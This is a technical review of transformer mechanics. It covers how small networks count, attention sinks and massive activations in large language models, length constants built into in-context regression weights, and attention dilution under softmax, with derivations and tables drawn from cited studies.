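Behrens and colleagues describe two ways to solve the task and found signs of both in trained networks:

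- In relation-based counting, each token compares itself with the others. When softmax attention includes a BoS token, more copies of a token leave less weight for the BoS token, and this weight stands in for the count.
- In inventory-based counting, attention mixes the whole string, and the feed-forward network recognises each symbol of the alphabet in the mixture and reads off how much of it there is.

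The first method can work with a single hidden unit in the feed-forward network, whereas the second, the inventory method, needs at least as many hidden units as there are symbols. The accuracy of the trained networks broadly followed these limits. Networks with ordinary softmax attention and no BoS token had no such stand-in for the count, so they had to use the inventory method.

A single hidden unit is consistent with the result of Yehudai and colleagues that the feed-forward layer must grow with the largest count, because their layer has to output the count as a number. The networks of Behrens and colleagues instead give each possible answer its own score and choose the highest. If each score is a straight line with its own slope and offset, a different line can be highest in each interval, so the hidden layer needs no extra bends.

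The inventory method should fail under length shift in the same way as the histogram construction of Yehudai and colleagues. The hand-built solutions of Behrens and colleagues assume a given length, which in some of them is encoded in the weights. The version with a BoS token should keep working as long as the counts stay within the trained range and unrelated tokens receive almost no attention. Behrens and colleagues did not test the networks at another length, so both the expected failure and the expected success are predictions.

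### Counts that become frequencies

A transformer can also fail on longer inputs even when it has learned to count at many lengths and doesn't rely on any fixed length. *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a large comparison of network types on 15 tasks. The training inputs had 1 to 40 tokens, and the test inputs had up to 500.

In the Cycle Navigation task, the input is a series of moves around a ring of five places, and each move is a step forward, a step back or no step. The final place depends only on the numbers of forward and backward steps. The best transformer averaged 61.9% accuracy on the longer inputs, where guessing would give 20%. The mean over ten seeds was 33.9%, so even partial success was unusual.

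Delétang and colleagues examined the attention of a trained transformer with five layers and eight heads per layer. In the first layer, the last token, from which the network reads its answer, picked out particular kinds of move, while other tokens spread their attention evenly over the string. The layer therefore recorded the share of the string that each kind of move made up, rather than the number of moves.

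One more forward step always changes the correct answer, but it changes the share of forward steps less as the string grows, by about 0.05 in a string of 20 moves and by 0.0025 in a string of 400. In the network's last layer, the vectors for strings of length 20 formed five clear clusters, one for each place on the ring. On longer strings, the clusters drifted towards the centre and merged.

Both this failure and those in contextual counting come from dividing by the softmax total, but here the length varied throughout training, so the network could not treat it as a constant. It could have used the single empty token at the end of each input as a reference, although Delétang and colleagues did not test this. Even with an exact reference, the later layers would have had to separate differences much smaller than any in training. The network failed because its weights had become tuned to short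 strings, not because the number of reference tokens had changed.

On most of the other tasks, Delétang and colleagues suspect that the cause is instead positional encodings taking on unfamiliar values. On the string-reversal task, the first-layer vectors at length 50 still resembled those at length 40, but those at length 150 were completely different.

All these networks are tiny by current standards and learned from artificial strings. This makes their circuits readable, but a wrong count in other models may have a different cause. In the larger language models studied in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, first-token accuracy in instruction-following mode was only 22%. Repairing only the output matrix raised it to 99.9%, so the error was in the last step, not in a reference that attention had used.

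## Do large language models keep constants in their attention?

Unlike the small counting networks, large language models have dozens of layers and learn from ordinary text. Many of them still produce a constant inside attention, usually from the first token of the text, and they break down without it. The evidence does not show that they also use this constant to measure how many other tokens there are.

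### A few very large numbers

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a handful of entries in a model's internal vectors are thousands of times larger than the rest. They call an entry a massive activation if its size exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In Meta's LLaMA2-7B, the largest entry is about 2,600 and the median is 0.2. A short sentence produces about 40,000 entries per layer, of which at most four are massive.

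These entries always occupy the same two places in the vector. In LLaMA2-7B they occur only at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-13B they occur only at the first token, whatever that token is. Mixtral-8x7B also has them at other punctuation marks and at words such as "and" and "of".

The values of massive activations hardly depend on the text. Across 100 texts, the largest one in LLaMA2-13B averaged −1,277.5 with a standard deviation of 14.6, or about 1%. Sun and colleagues tested whether the model needs these activations by changing them in the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero raised LLaMA2-13B's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 4.88 to 5,729, whereas setting the same number of ordinary entries to zero did not raise it. Setting the massive activations to their average over many texts left the perplexity at 4.88. The model therefore needs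 these activations but, as with a bias term, does not need them to carry information about the text.

### How the numbers become a constant in attention

Before each attention step, the network divides every token's vector by a measure of its overall size. If two entries are enormous, as in tokens with massive activations, they determine that size almost alone, and the division pushes the other entries close to zero. These tokens therefore enter attention with nearly the same vector whatever word they stand for, which makes their keys and values nearly constant. Other tokens' queries match these keys much better than they match ordinary keys, so most of the attention goes to these tokens.

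Sun and colleagues split the attention output for token $i$ into two parts, where $C$ is the set of tokens with massive activations:

$$\text{output}_i=\sum_{j\in C}a_{ij}\,v_j+\sum_{j\notin C}a_{ij}\,v_j$$

For the input "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", $C$ contains "Summer" and the first full stop. The first sum was nearly identical for all later tokens, and within a given layer it was also very similar across inputs. It therefore acts as a constant that the layer adds to every token.

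The second sum can change a lot while the first stays nearly constant. If the share of attention on $C$ rises from 90% to 95%, the first sum grows by about 6%, but the weight left for all other tokens halves. The plotted inputs are only a sentence or two long, so they do not show whether the first sum stays constant as a text grows.

### Giving the model an explicit bias

If models build this constant because attention has no bias term, supplying one should make the massive activations unnecessary. Sun and colleagues gave each head an extra learned key $k'$ and value $v'$ that belong to no token. With $s_{ij}$ for the ordinary attention scores and $s'_i$ for the score of $k'$, the output becomes

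$$\text{output}_i=\frac{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}\,v_j+e^{s'_i}\,v'}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}+e^{s'_i}}$$

They trained three versions of GPT-2, a small language model, on about 2 billion tokens each. The first was standard, the second had a learned sink token in front of every training text, and the third had the explicit keys and values. All three reached the same validation score of 3.04. The paper calls this perplexity, but it is probably the loss, which would mean a perplexity of about 21. The massive activations disappeared only in the third model, where most of the attention went to the extra key even in the first layers. The sink token presumably didn't remove them because the network still had to turn an ordinary input vector into a suitable key and value.

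Massive activations remained when Sun and colleagues added only a learned constant vector to the attention output, after the softmax. They also remained when the extra key and value were both fixed at zero.

An attention sink is a token that draws much of the attention but carries little information. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) narrowed down what the model needs. They counted a head as having a sink if a given token received more than 30% of its attention on average. They trained language models of about 60 million parameters, excluding word vectors, with several kinds of bias.

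| Addition to the model | Heads with a sink on the addition | Heads with a sink on the first text token | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| Learned sink token | 74.12% | 0.00% | 3.72 |
| Learned key and value | 72.76% | 0.04% | 3.72 |
| Learned key, value fixed at zero | 73.34% | 0.00% | 3.72 |
| Learned value added after the softmax | – | 17.53% | 3.73 |

A learned key with a value of zero fully replaced the first token as the sink, and this model had no massive activations either. The sink therefore mainly absorbs attention. This fits Gu and colleagues' measurements of LLaMA3-8B, where the first token's value vector is much shorter than those of other tokens. Its key is also short, but it still gets a high score because it points in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries. The first token therefore acts largely through the softmax denominator,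 by shrinking the other tokens' contributions. In the counting circuits, by contrast, the bias token's value vector also supplied the falling curve that the network needed to read off a count.

### Registers in vision transformers

Vision transformers process an image as a set of patches and have no causal mask, so every patch is visible to the same number of tokens. Sun and colleagues found massive activations in some but not all of these models, at patches that differed from image to image.

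In 2023, Darcet and colleagues proposed adding learned tokens, called registers, to the image patches, and suggested that registers collect information about the whole image. Sun and colleagues tested this idea by replacing every register's vector, in every layer, with its average over 10,000 images, which removes anything specific to the current image. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification test, changed by at most 0.2 percentage points in four model sizes and stayed at 87.0% in the largest. In that model, all the massive activations were in just one of the four registers. The registers therefore work as biases in classification. The test does not cover tasks such as outlining objects, where image-specific information in a register might matter more.

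### Taking the constant away

To write the next token, a language model uses the stored keys and values of all earlier tokens, and this store grows with the text. One way to limit it is to keep only the most recent tokens. In an experiment on long texts, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) showed in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* that this method fails as soon as the first tokens, which act as the sink, drop out.

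"Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks" reports a test of Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens. The model's perplexity was 5,158.07 when the cache held only the latest 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when it held the first four tokens and the latest 1,020. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so losing the meaning of the opening words did not cause the high perplexity.

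Tests on other models varied how many of the first tokens the cache kept. The cache held 4,096 tokens in total for Llama-2-7B and 2,048 for the others.

| Perplexity with this many first tokens kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 10.51 | 9.59 | 9.54 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 15.00 | 14.99 | 14.98 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 | 12.09 | 12.02 |
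| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 |

The number of tokens in the softmax is the same along each row, so a change in that number cannot cause the damage. Xiao and colleagues attribute it to losing a large term in the denominator. If a sink with a value vector near zero holds 80% of the attention, removing it multiplies the contribution of every remaining token by five, and later layers were never trained on outputs of that size.

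Removing the first tokens affects answers just as much. Xiao and colleagues fed a long stream of school science questions to Llama-2-70B-Chat. On the easier set, it answered 91.37% correctly with the first four tokens kept in the cache and 0.12% without them, compared with 91.29% when asked one question at a time. According to MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, software from Hugging Face and Nvidia now uses the mechanism, as do OpenAI models.

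Xiao and colleagues say that language models typically spread the sink over several first tokens, and they suspect this is because the training texts had no common first token. Llama-2's training data contained start markers, but cutting the text into chunks afterwards left a more or less random token at the front of each chunk. The table supports the claim of a spread-out sink only for Llama-2-7B, since one token is enough for the other three models.

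A further test used models with 160 million parameters. When every training text began with a learned sink token, keeping that one token gave a perplexity of 18.01, while the standard model needed its first two tokens to reach 18.05. Without any first tokens, perplexity was 1,235 for the model with the sink token and 27.87 for the standard model. Training with a dedicated constant thus makes the model depend heavily on a single token, which is acceptable only if that token is always present.

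### Why one token is safer than many

A BoS token meets that condition because the software can place exactly one in front of any input. Counts such as four brackets or 256 zeros can change when the data change. The causal mask also favours the first token. As *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out, every later token can attend to it, but none can change its vector.

Training data can override this preference for the first token. When Gu and colleagues put the same token in the second or third position of every training text, the sink formed on that token instead. This is the closest parallel in language models to the counting networks that settled on closing brackets, because the model built its constant on something that never varied in training.

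However, a first token does not guarantee a sink for every input. When Gu and colleagues filled the whole input with copies of one token, the sink disappeared in Mistral and LLaMA models, whose rotary encodings leave identical tokens with identical vectors.

The sink's share of the attention can also change with length, even though the number of sinks does not. Suppose one sink holds 80% of the weight when there are 1,000 other tokens with equal scores. If the scores stay the same, its share falls to 50% with 4,000 other tokens and to 9% with 40,000. Gu and colleagues did find that fewer heads passed their threshold on longer inputs. The streaming method avoids the problem by capping the number of stored tokens, and it also numbers positions within the store instead of within the text. This keeps the model close to its training conditions, but it loses everything between the first tokens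 and the recent ones.

These results show that large models use constants, but not that they rely on a token count, because the streaming experiment removes the sink altogether and measures only a general collapse. A test comparable to removing one bracket out of four would change the number of sinks and check whether some estimate changes in proportion.

The four line breaks come close to such a test by accident. If they were the first four tokens, they too had identical vectors, so Llama-2-13B had four sinks in its store instead of its usual one. In the 80% example, this would cut the weight on all other tokens from 20% to about 6%. Yet perplexity rose only from 5.40 to 5.60, so next-word prediction doesn't seem to depend much on the number of sinks. Perplexity is a coarse measure, though, and a model could still use the sink as a reference in the rare cases when it has to count.

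### Rival explanations of attention sinks

The usual explanation for attention sinks is that softmax weights must sum to one even when no token is relevant to a head, so a head with nothing to add puts its attention on a token with a negligible value vector. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this the no-op theory in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies. They also describe three other accounts, in which sinks result from a chain of unusually large weights and activations, act as the implicit bias that Sun and colleagues described, or serve as fixed reference points in the space of the model's vectors. They regard these accounts as complementary.

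Experiments that relax the sum-to-one rule give the no-op theory its best support. Gu and colleagues replaced the softmax with a sigmoid function that scores each token independently, without normalisation. In 1-billion-parameter models, the proportion of heads with a sink fell from 45.11% to 2.46%, and the massive activations disappeared. Validation loss rose slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10.

Results are less consistent for a milder change, which adds 1 to the softmax denominator. The survey cites a study in which this change cut attention to the first token from 65% to 3.3%. But the change is equivalent to adding a key and value of zero, and that addition did not remove the massive activations in the GPT-2 test. In the streaming tests, a model trained this way still needed to keep the first tokens in its store.

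In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace the massive activation in Alibaba's Qwen3-4B to the seventh layer, where normalisation and the feed-forward network together amplify the first token's vector. After that layer, the vector points in almost the same direction for every input. Shi and colleagues conclude that sinks result from this rigid vector, not from the softmax.

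They also tested how much of the vector the model needs by blanking out part or all of it before each later attention step. Blanking 10% of the entries raised the average score on five benchmarks slightly, from 64.43 to 64.91, while blanking all of them lowered it to 37.89. When they fine-tuned the model with the whole vector blanked, it reached 62.24, so the network can largely adapt to losing this sink.

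The single-layer account explains how Qwen3-4B builds its sink better than why a model needs one. Massive activations seem to be a common way of building a sink, but not the only one, since removing them does not always remove the sink. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) finds that some changes to the normalisation eliminate massive activations but leave the sinks in place. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites another study that got the same result by weakening the gradients that reach the value vectors during training. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) held the massive entries at fixed values and concluded that the causal link between massive activations and sinks depends on the architecture.

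Researchers also disagree about what the sink is for. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) contrasts the no-op view with the idea that the model stores information at the sink and retrieves it later. The second idea is hard to reconcile with the averaging experiments of Sun and colleagues, at least for the massive activations. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue that sinks keep token vectors from mixing too much across many layers, and they find that context length affects how sinks behave.

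*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* concludes that sinks let a head ignore distant text when only nearby words help, and that models trained only on long texts don't need sinks for this. A sink's strength may therefore be fitted to the lengths seen in training, even in a model that never uses the sink to count.

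## What happens when the number of in-context examples changes?

The training length can be read directly off the weights of a model trained on in-context regression. In-context learning means picking up a new task from examples in the input, without changing the weights. In the regression version, the prompt contains $N$ pairs $(x, y)$ followed by a query $x_q$, and the model must predict the query's $y$. Each prompt follows its own linear rule $y = w\cdot x$, where $w$ is a hidden vector of $d$ numbers, so the model has to estimate $w$ from the examples.

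### The trained weights contain N

In *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) solved this problem for one layer of linear attention, which leaves out the softmax. Each example is a single token that holds $x_i$ and $y_i$. The layer gives example $i$ the score $x_i^\top A\,x_q$, where $A$ is a learned matrix. It then multiplies each score by $y_i$, adds up the results and divides by the number of examples.

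The inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Lambda$, which gives how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. The entries of $w$ are independent with variance 1. Training uses gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, to minimise the average error over all such tasks.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, from suitable starting weights, training reaches the lowest error this layer can achieve. Given $M$ examples in a test prompt, the trained layer predicts

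$$\hat y=x_q^\top\,\Gamma^{-1}\Big(\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}y_i x_i\Big),\qquad \Gamma=\Big(1+\frac1N\Big)\Lambda+\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)}{N}\,I$$

Here $\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)$ is the sum of the variances and $I$ is the identity matrix. The number $M$ comes from the prompt, but $N$, the number of examples in training, is fixed in the weights.

A short calculation confirms the formula and shows where $N$ comes from. Because $y_i=x_i^\top w$, the average of $y_i x_i$ equals $Sw$, where $S$ is the average of $x_i x_i^\top$ over the examples. With unlimited examples $S$ would equal $\Lambda$, and multiplying by $\Lambda^{-1}$ would recover $w$ exactly. With $n$ examples $S$ is noisy, and for Gaussian inputs

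$$\mathbb{E}[S^2]=\Big(1+\frac1n\Big)\Lambda^2+\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)}{n}\,\Lambda$$

The matrix with the lowest mean squared error satisfies $A\,\mathbb{E}[S^2]=\Lambda$. Its solution is $\Gamma^{-1}$ with $n$ in place of $N$.

The terms with $1/N$ shrink the prediction towards zero. An average over few examples is noisy, and shrinking the prediction reduces the noise but also underestimates the signal, so the best amount of shrinkage depends on the number of examples. Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023) prove in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?* that for each $N$ exactly one matrix minimises the error. Their formula also allows for noise in the $y$ values, by adding to $\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)$ the ratio of the noise variance to the variance of $w$'s entries. Without noise, it reduces to the formula above.

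### A worked example in 20 dimensions

Suppose $d=20$, the covariance is the identity and the $y$ values contain no noise. Then $\Gamma^{-1}$ is a single number, the factor $s=N/(N+d+1)$. Training on 40 examples gives $40/61\approx0.656$. As a share of the mean squared signal, the error on a prompt with $M$ examples is

$$(1-s)^2+s^2\,\frac{d+1}{M}$$

which agrees with the exact error in the theorem of Zhang and colleagues. The part with $M$ is the noise in the average, and it vanishes as examples accumulate. The part $(1-s)^2$ remains. A layer trained on 40 examples therefore leaves $(21/61)^2$, or about 12%, of the squared signal unexplained however many examples the test prompt contains. Training on 400 examples gives a factor of 0.950 and leaves about 0.25%.

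The table gives the error, calculated from these formulas, as a percentage of the squared signal. Always predicting zero would give an error of 100%. The last column is for a layer that divides by its training length.

| Test examples | Best factor for that number | Trained on 40 | Trained on 400 | Trained on 40, always divides by 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68% | 102% | 190% | 76% |
| 20 | 51% | 57% | 95% | 56% |
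| 40 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 34% |
| 80 | 21% | 23% | 24% | 55% |
| 400 | 5% | 14% | 5% | 3,314% |
| No limit | 0% | 12% | 0.25% | grows without limit |

Zhang and colleagues summarise the effect of the two lengths with an upper bound on the error of order $1/M+1/N^2$. The $1/N^2$ term corresponds to the 12% that remains. In this example the term is $(21/N)^2$, which is about 28% for $N=40$ and 0.28% for $N=400$, so this part of the bound is loose for short training prompts and nearly exact for long ones.

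They point out that the error falls faster with training length than with test length. However, the table shows that training on longer prompts can increase the error on short test prompts. On a prompt of 10 examples, the layer trained on prompts of 400 examples has almost twice the error of the layer trained on prompts of 40, because it barely shrinks a very noisy average. The bound doesn't reflect this increase in error because it drops the shrinkage from the part that depends on $M$.

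Most of the error at 40 examples is unrelated to length shift. Without noise, ordinary least squares needs only 20 examples to recover $w$ exactly, while a single linear layer misses a third of the signal even at its training length. The effect of the training constant is the difference between each layer's error and the error in the best-factor column.

When the $y$ values are noisy, how much a mismatch hurts accuracy depends on the covariance. Wu and colleagues compare the trained layer with ridge regression, a form of least squares with a penalty on large weights. The best penalty depends on the number of examples, and ridge regression can set it for each prompt. When the noise is at least comparable to the signal and $M$ is close to $N$, the layer's error above the unavoidable noise is of the same order as ridge regression's.

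The gap can widen on prompts much shorter than those used in training. If the variances along the main directions of the input fall as $1, 2^{-a}, 3^{-a}$ and so on, with $a>1$, the layer's excess error exceeds ridge regression's by a factor of order $(N/M)^{1/a}$. With $a=2$ and a prompt one-tenth of the training length ($M=N/10$), that factor is about three, ignoring constants. If instead all the variance is spread evenly over fewer directions than there are examples, the two errors remain of the same order.

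### Dividing by the training length

Zhang and colleagues design the layer to divide the sum of $y_i x_i$ by the actual number of examples. Without this division, the sum grows as examples are added, and the learned weights have to scale it down.

In *Fine-grained Analysis of In-context Linear Estimation*, Li, Rawat and Oymak (2024) prove that for linear attention of this kind, with noiseless inputs and identity covariance, the best matrix for $n$ examples is $I/(n+d+1)$. With $n=40$ and $d=20$, the layer multiplies the raw sum by $1/61$. This is the same as dividing by 40 and then multiplying by 0.656, so the two kinds of layer make identical predictions at the training length.

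When the number of examples $M$ changes, the layer without division makes predictions that average $M/61$ times the correct value. This is about a third of the correct value for 20 examples, 1.3 times for 80 and 6.6 times for 400. With more than 101 examples, its error exceeds that of always predicting zero. A layer that divides by the actual number of examples eventually stops improving as more are added, but it doesn't get worse.

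The ranking reverses on shorter prompts, where the layer that corrects for length does worse. With 10 examples, the layer that divides by 10 has an error of 102%, against 76% for the layer without division. That layer's prediction shrinks when there are fewer examples, whereas dividing by 10 restores the full size of a noisy average.

Like the errors predicted for counting networks, the overestimate on long prompts grows in a known proportion as a count changes. But here the training count is part of the weight matrix, and no bracket or BoS token acts as a reference. The histogram construction similarly has a fixed input length built into it.

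### Trained softmax transformers

Larger transformers can do far better on this task. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), Garg, Tsipras and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT-2-type model with 9.5 million parameters from scratch on the noiseless 20-dimensional task from the worked example. Their work made in-context regression a standard test. They averaged the loss over every prefix of each training prompt, so a single model learned to predict from many different numbers of examples.

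The model's error, on the same scale as the table, was 2% with 20 examples and 0.06% with 40. One linear layer trained for exactly 40 examples has a 34% error. Garg and colleagues also tested averaging the $y_i x_i$ and found it much worse than the transformer. The full model evidently learned a better method than the one-layer formula, so we can't use the formula to predict how such a model behaves at a new length.

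Zhang and colleagues tested that directly with GPT-2 models trained on prompts of up to 40, 70 or 100 examples. The error spiked as soon as a test prompt contained more examples than the longest training prompt, whether the covariance had been fixed in training or varied between prompts.

Shrinkage cannot produce a spike, because in the linear layer extra examples always reduce the error. Zhang and colleagues instead suspect the learned absolute positional encodings. If training never reaches the later positions, the vectors for those positions keep their random starting values. They did not test this, but they cite a concurrent study in which removing the encodings improved performance on longer prompts. In their own experiment, the spike was smaller when the test inputs had higher variance, which they could not explain.

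*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studies single-layer softmax attention models without positional encodings. The models were trained on prompts of 40 slightly noisy, five-dimensional examples and tested at other lengths. Their error kept falling as prompts grew beyond 40 examples. Models with two or more heads performed almost identically to each other and better than models with one.

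The weights of the two-head model explain why its predictions do not grow with the prompt. Each head averages the $y$ values with softmax weights proportional to $\exp(\omega\,x_i\cdot x_q)$ and multiplies the result by a number $\mu$. The heads learn opposite signs, with $\omega\approx\pm0.13$ and $\mu\approx\pm3.5$. For such small $\omega$ the softmax is nearly linear, and the sum of the two heads is approximately

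$$\hat y\approx 2\mu\omega\cdot\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}y_i\,(x_i-\bar x)\cdot x_q$$

where $\bar x$ is the mean of the example inputs. The softmax supplies the $1/M$, so the weights do not have to. He and colleagues contrast this with linear attention that needs an explicit normalisation factor and generalises poorly to longer prompts. Zhang and colleagues reach a more favourable result for linear attention because their layer includes that factor.

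The softmax layer may still contain a shrinkage suited to 40 examples. Its reported weights give $2\mu\omega\approx0.91$, and the formula of Wu and colleagues gives 0.86 for linear attention on the same task. A factor of 0.91 leaves less than 1% of the squared signal unexplained, and 0.86 leaves only about 2%. Little shrinkage is needed because 40 examples are enough to estimate a rule in five dimensions well. In 20 dimensions, the same number of examples would require much stronger shrinkage. The experiment therefore shows that softmax attention avoids the runaway predictions of an unnormalised sum, but it only weakly tests whether the weights are tuned to the training length.

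### One model for many lengths

Training on prompts of different lengths does not remove the problem if the architecture cannot adjust its scale. Li and colleagues compared linear attention with H3, a state-space model that combines tokens through a learned filter instead of attention scores. They trained each model to minimise the average error over all prompt lengths from 1 to a maximum of 30, 50 or 80 examples, again in 20 dimensions.

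The two architectures can reach the same lowest error if a separate model is trained for each length and the examples are independent. When a single model was trained for all lengths, H3 had a lower average error, and Li and colleagues describe it as more consistent on longer contexts. They trained each model from 20 starting points and plotted the best result, so the comparison reflects what the architectures can achieve more than how a typical training run performs.

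Linear attention has difficulty because its ideal multiplier for $n$ examples is $1/(n+21)$, but it must use the same matrix for every $n$. The multiplier that minimises the average error over lengths 1 to 80 is about $1/75$, which is ideal for a prompt of 54 examples. In general, the compromise suits a length about two-thirds of the maximum. A model trained this way is still tuned to one length, even though the length varied in training, and its predictions still grow in proportion to the prompt's length.

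H3's filter can weight an example by its distance from the query, and Li and colleagues attribute H3's advantage to this ability. If the filter's values decline with distance, each additional example adds less to the total, which keeps long prompts from inflating the prediction. But the earliest examples then count for less, even though they are as informative as the latest.

### Correcting the scale with temperature

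Changing a trained model's attention temperature, the number that divides the scores before the softmax, is one way to adjust the model without retraining it. Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, derive the best temperature for in-context regression, using an approximate softmax that keeps the normalisation but is simple enough to analyse. They study shifts in the inputs, the linear rules and the noise rather than in prompt length, but length appears in the result.

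Suppose that in training the inputs and the entries of $w$ have variance 1. At test time the inputs have variance $a$, the entries of $w$ have variance $b$, and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. For a prompt of $l$ tokens, counting the query, the best temperature is approximately

$$\tau_{\text{opt}}\approx a+\frac1l\Big(\frac{\sigma^2}{b}+a\,d\Big)$$

Noisier examples need a higher temperature, but noise has less effect as the prompt grows. When inputs and rules average zero, as they do here, dividing the scores by $\tau$ divides the prediction by $\tau$, so the temperature has the same effect as the shrinkage in the linear layer. With $a=b=1$ and no noise, the formula gives $1+d/l$, which nearly equals the $1+(d+1)/N$ that $\Gamma$ contributes when the covariance is the identity.

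This similarity complicates the claim that temperature corrects for distribution shift. When the prompt has as many tokens as the input has dimensions, the formula gives a temperature of about 2 even without distribution shift. Demir and Doğan assume pretrained weights that contain almost no shrinkage for short prompts, and they note that these weights are not guaranteed to be optimal. Part of the improvement on short prompts may therefore come from temperature adding the missing shrinkage.

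The same reasoning suggests a correction for length shift, which they did not test. In the worked example, if a layer trained on 40 examples is given 400, dividing its prediction by $(1+21/400)/(1+21/40)\approx0.69$ would lower its error from 14% to 5%, the best a single factor can achieve. One factor fully corrects the mismatch here only because the covariance is the identity. If some input directions vary more than others, $\Gamma$ shrinks the low-variance directions more strongly, and no single temperature can correct the mismatch in every direction. In full softmax attention, the temperature also changes how concentrated the attention weights are.

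Demir and Doğan also tested temperature changes on Llama2-7B, using science questions with some wrong answers among the in-context examples. Their theorem does not cover such a model, so they used a rule of thumb that sets the temperature from the ratio of the attention scores' variance to their mean. Adjusting the temperature increased the share of exactly correct answers, and the best temperature rose with the proportion of wrong examples, as the regression theory predicts for noise. They also varied the number of examples, but the prompts always contained wrong answers, so the test does not isolate the effect of length.

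## Why does attention tuned at one length lose its sharpness at another?

In the linear regression layer, the training length appears as a number in the weights. A head that looks up a single token depends on the training length less visibly, through the gap between that token's score and the others. Once the gap is wide enough for the training inputs, widening it further barely reduces the loss. On longer inputs, the same gap leaves more of the attention on the other tokens, an effect called attention dilution.

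### How much weight does one token keep?

Suppose a head can see $n$ tokens, and the score of one target exceeds the scores of the other $n-1$ tokens, which are all equal, by $D$. The softmax then gives the target a weight of

$$a=\frac{e^{D}}{e^{D}+(n-1)}=\frac{1}{1+(n-1)e^{-D}}$$

With $D=8$, each competitor has about 1/3,000 of the target's weight. Together, 999 competitors have a third of the target's weight, and 9,999 have more than three times its weight.

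| Visible tokens | Target's weight with $D=8$ | $D$ needed for a weight of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.97 | 5.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 8.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.23 | 10.3 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 12.6 |

Solving for $D$ gives $\log(n-1)+\log\frac{a}{1-a}$. To hold the weight steady, $D$ must increase by the logarithm of the factor by which $n$ grows, which is about 2.3 for a tenfold increase and 0.7 for a doubling. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens requires multiplying the scores by only 1.29, but a trained head cannot make this adjustment.

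Whether a smaller weight leads to a wrong answer depends on the other tokens' value vectors. If they are zero, the output shrinks but keeps its direction. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) gives an example with nonzero value vectors, in which the network must decide whether a string of zeros and ones starts with a 1. Its head gives the first symbol a score of $c$ and every other symbol a score of 0. Each 1 then moves the output toward "yes" and each 0 toward "no", in proportion to its weight. The first symbol is certain to determine the answer only if it holds more than half of the weight, which requires $c>\log(n-1)$ for a string of $n$ symbols. Training on strings up to some length can therefore stop at a $c$ that is too small for longer ones.

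This network does better on random strings than in the worst case, because the contributions of the zeros and ones largely cancel. Even if $c$ is only just large enough for strings of 10 symbols, the network classifies about 60% of random strings of 1,000 symbols correctly. Chiang and Cholak's trained networks behaved similarly. After training on strings of 10 symbols, they did hardly better than guessing on strings of 1,000, and even training on strings of up to 300 symbols did not give perfect accuracy. Networks trained on shorter strings gave the first symbol less attention in the test.

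### The dispersion theorem

A head with a large enough $D$ could cope with any length that occurs in practice. However, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that no fixed set of weights stays sharp at every length. If the highest and lowest scores in a head differ by at most $\delta$, and the temperature is $\theta$, then no token's weight can exceed $e^{\delta/\theta}/n$. The theorem extends this bound to a whole transformer under four assumptions:

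- The input vectors come from a finite set, such as a vocabulary.
- The network consists only of softmax attention and feed-forward layers, all of them continuous functions.
- Each head attends to the whole input.
- The temperature is above zero and does not change with length.

A finite set of vectors is bounded. Continuous feed-forward layers keep the vectors bounded, and an average of vectors is never longer than the longest of them. Queries, keys and their dot products therefore stay within limits that do not depend on $n$. With $\delta$ fixed, every attention weight eventually falls below any chosen positive value as $n$ grows. The result also covers models with a causal mask, because the last token attends to the whole input. The theorem does not cover ALiBi, because its penalty grows without limit, but ALiBi stays sharp by giving distant tokens almost no weight.

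The theorem does not give the length at which the loss starts to matter, but it can be estimated from $\delta$, the spread between the highest and lowest scores. Veličković and colleagues measured $\delta$ in Google's Gemma models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. In the 2-billion-parameter model, it averaged 5.69 and reached 14.78 in one head. Even if one token had the highest score and all the others the lowest, a spread of 5.69 would give that token only 7% of the weight at 4,000 tokens. With a spread of 14.78, it could keep half the weight up to about 2.6 million tokens.

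Veličković and colleagues observed this loss of sharpness in a network trained on a task called maximum retrieval. Each item in a set has a priority and a class, and the network must name the class of the item with the highest priority. A network with a single attention head learned the task on sets of up to 16 items. Averaged over ten training runs, its accuracy was 98.6% on 16 items, 89.7% on 128, 53.8% on 1,024 and 12.4% on 16,384. Guessing among the ten classes would give about 10%. The attention weights were sharp on the small sets but spread out on the large ones.

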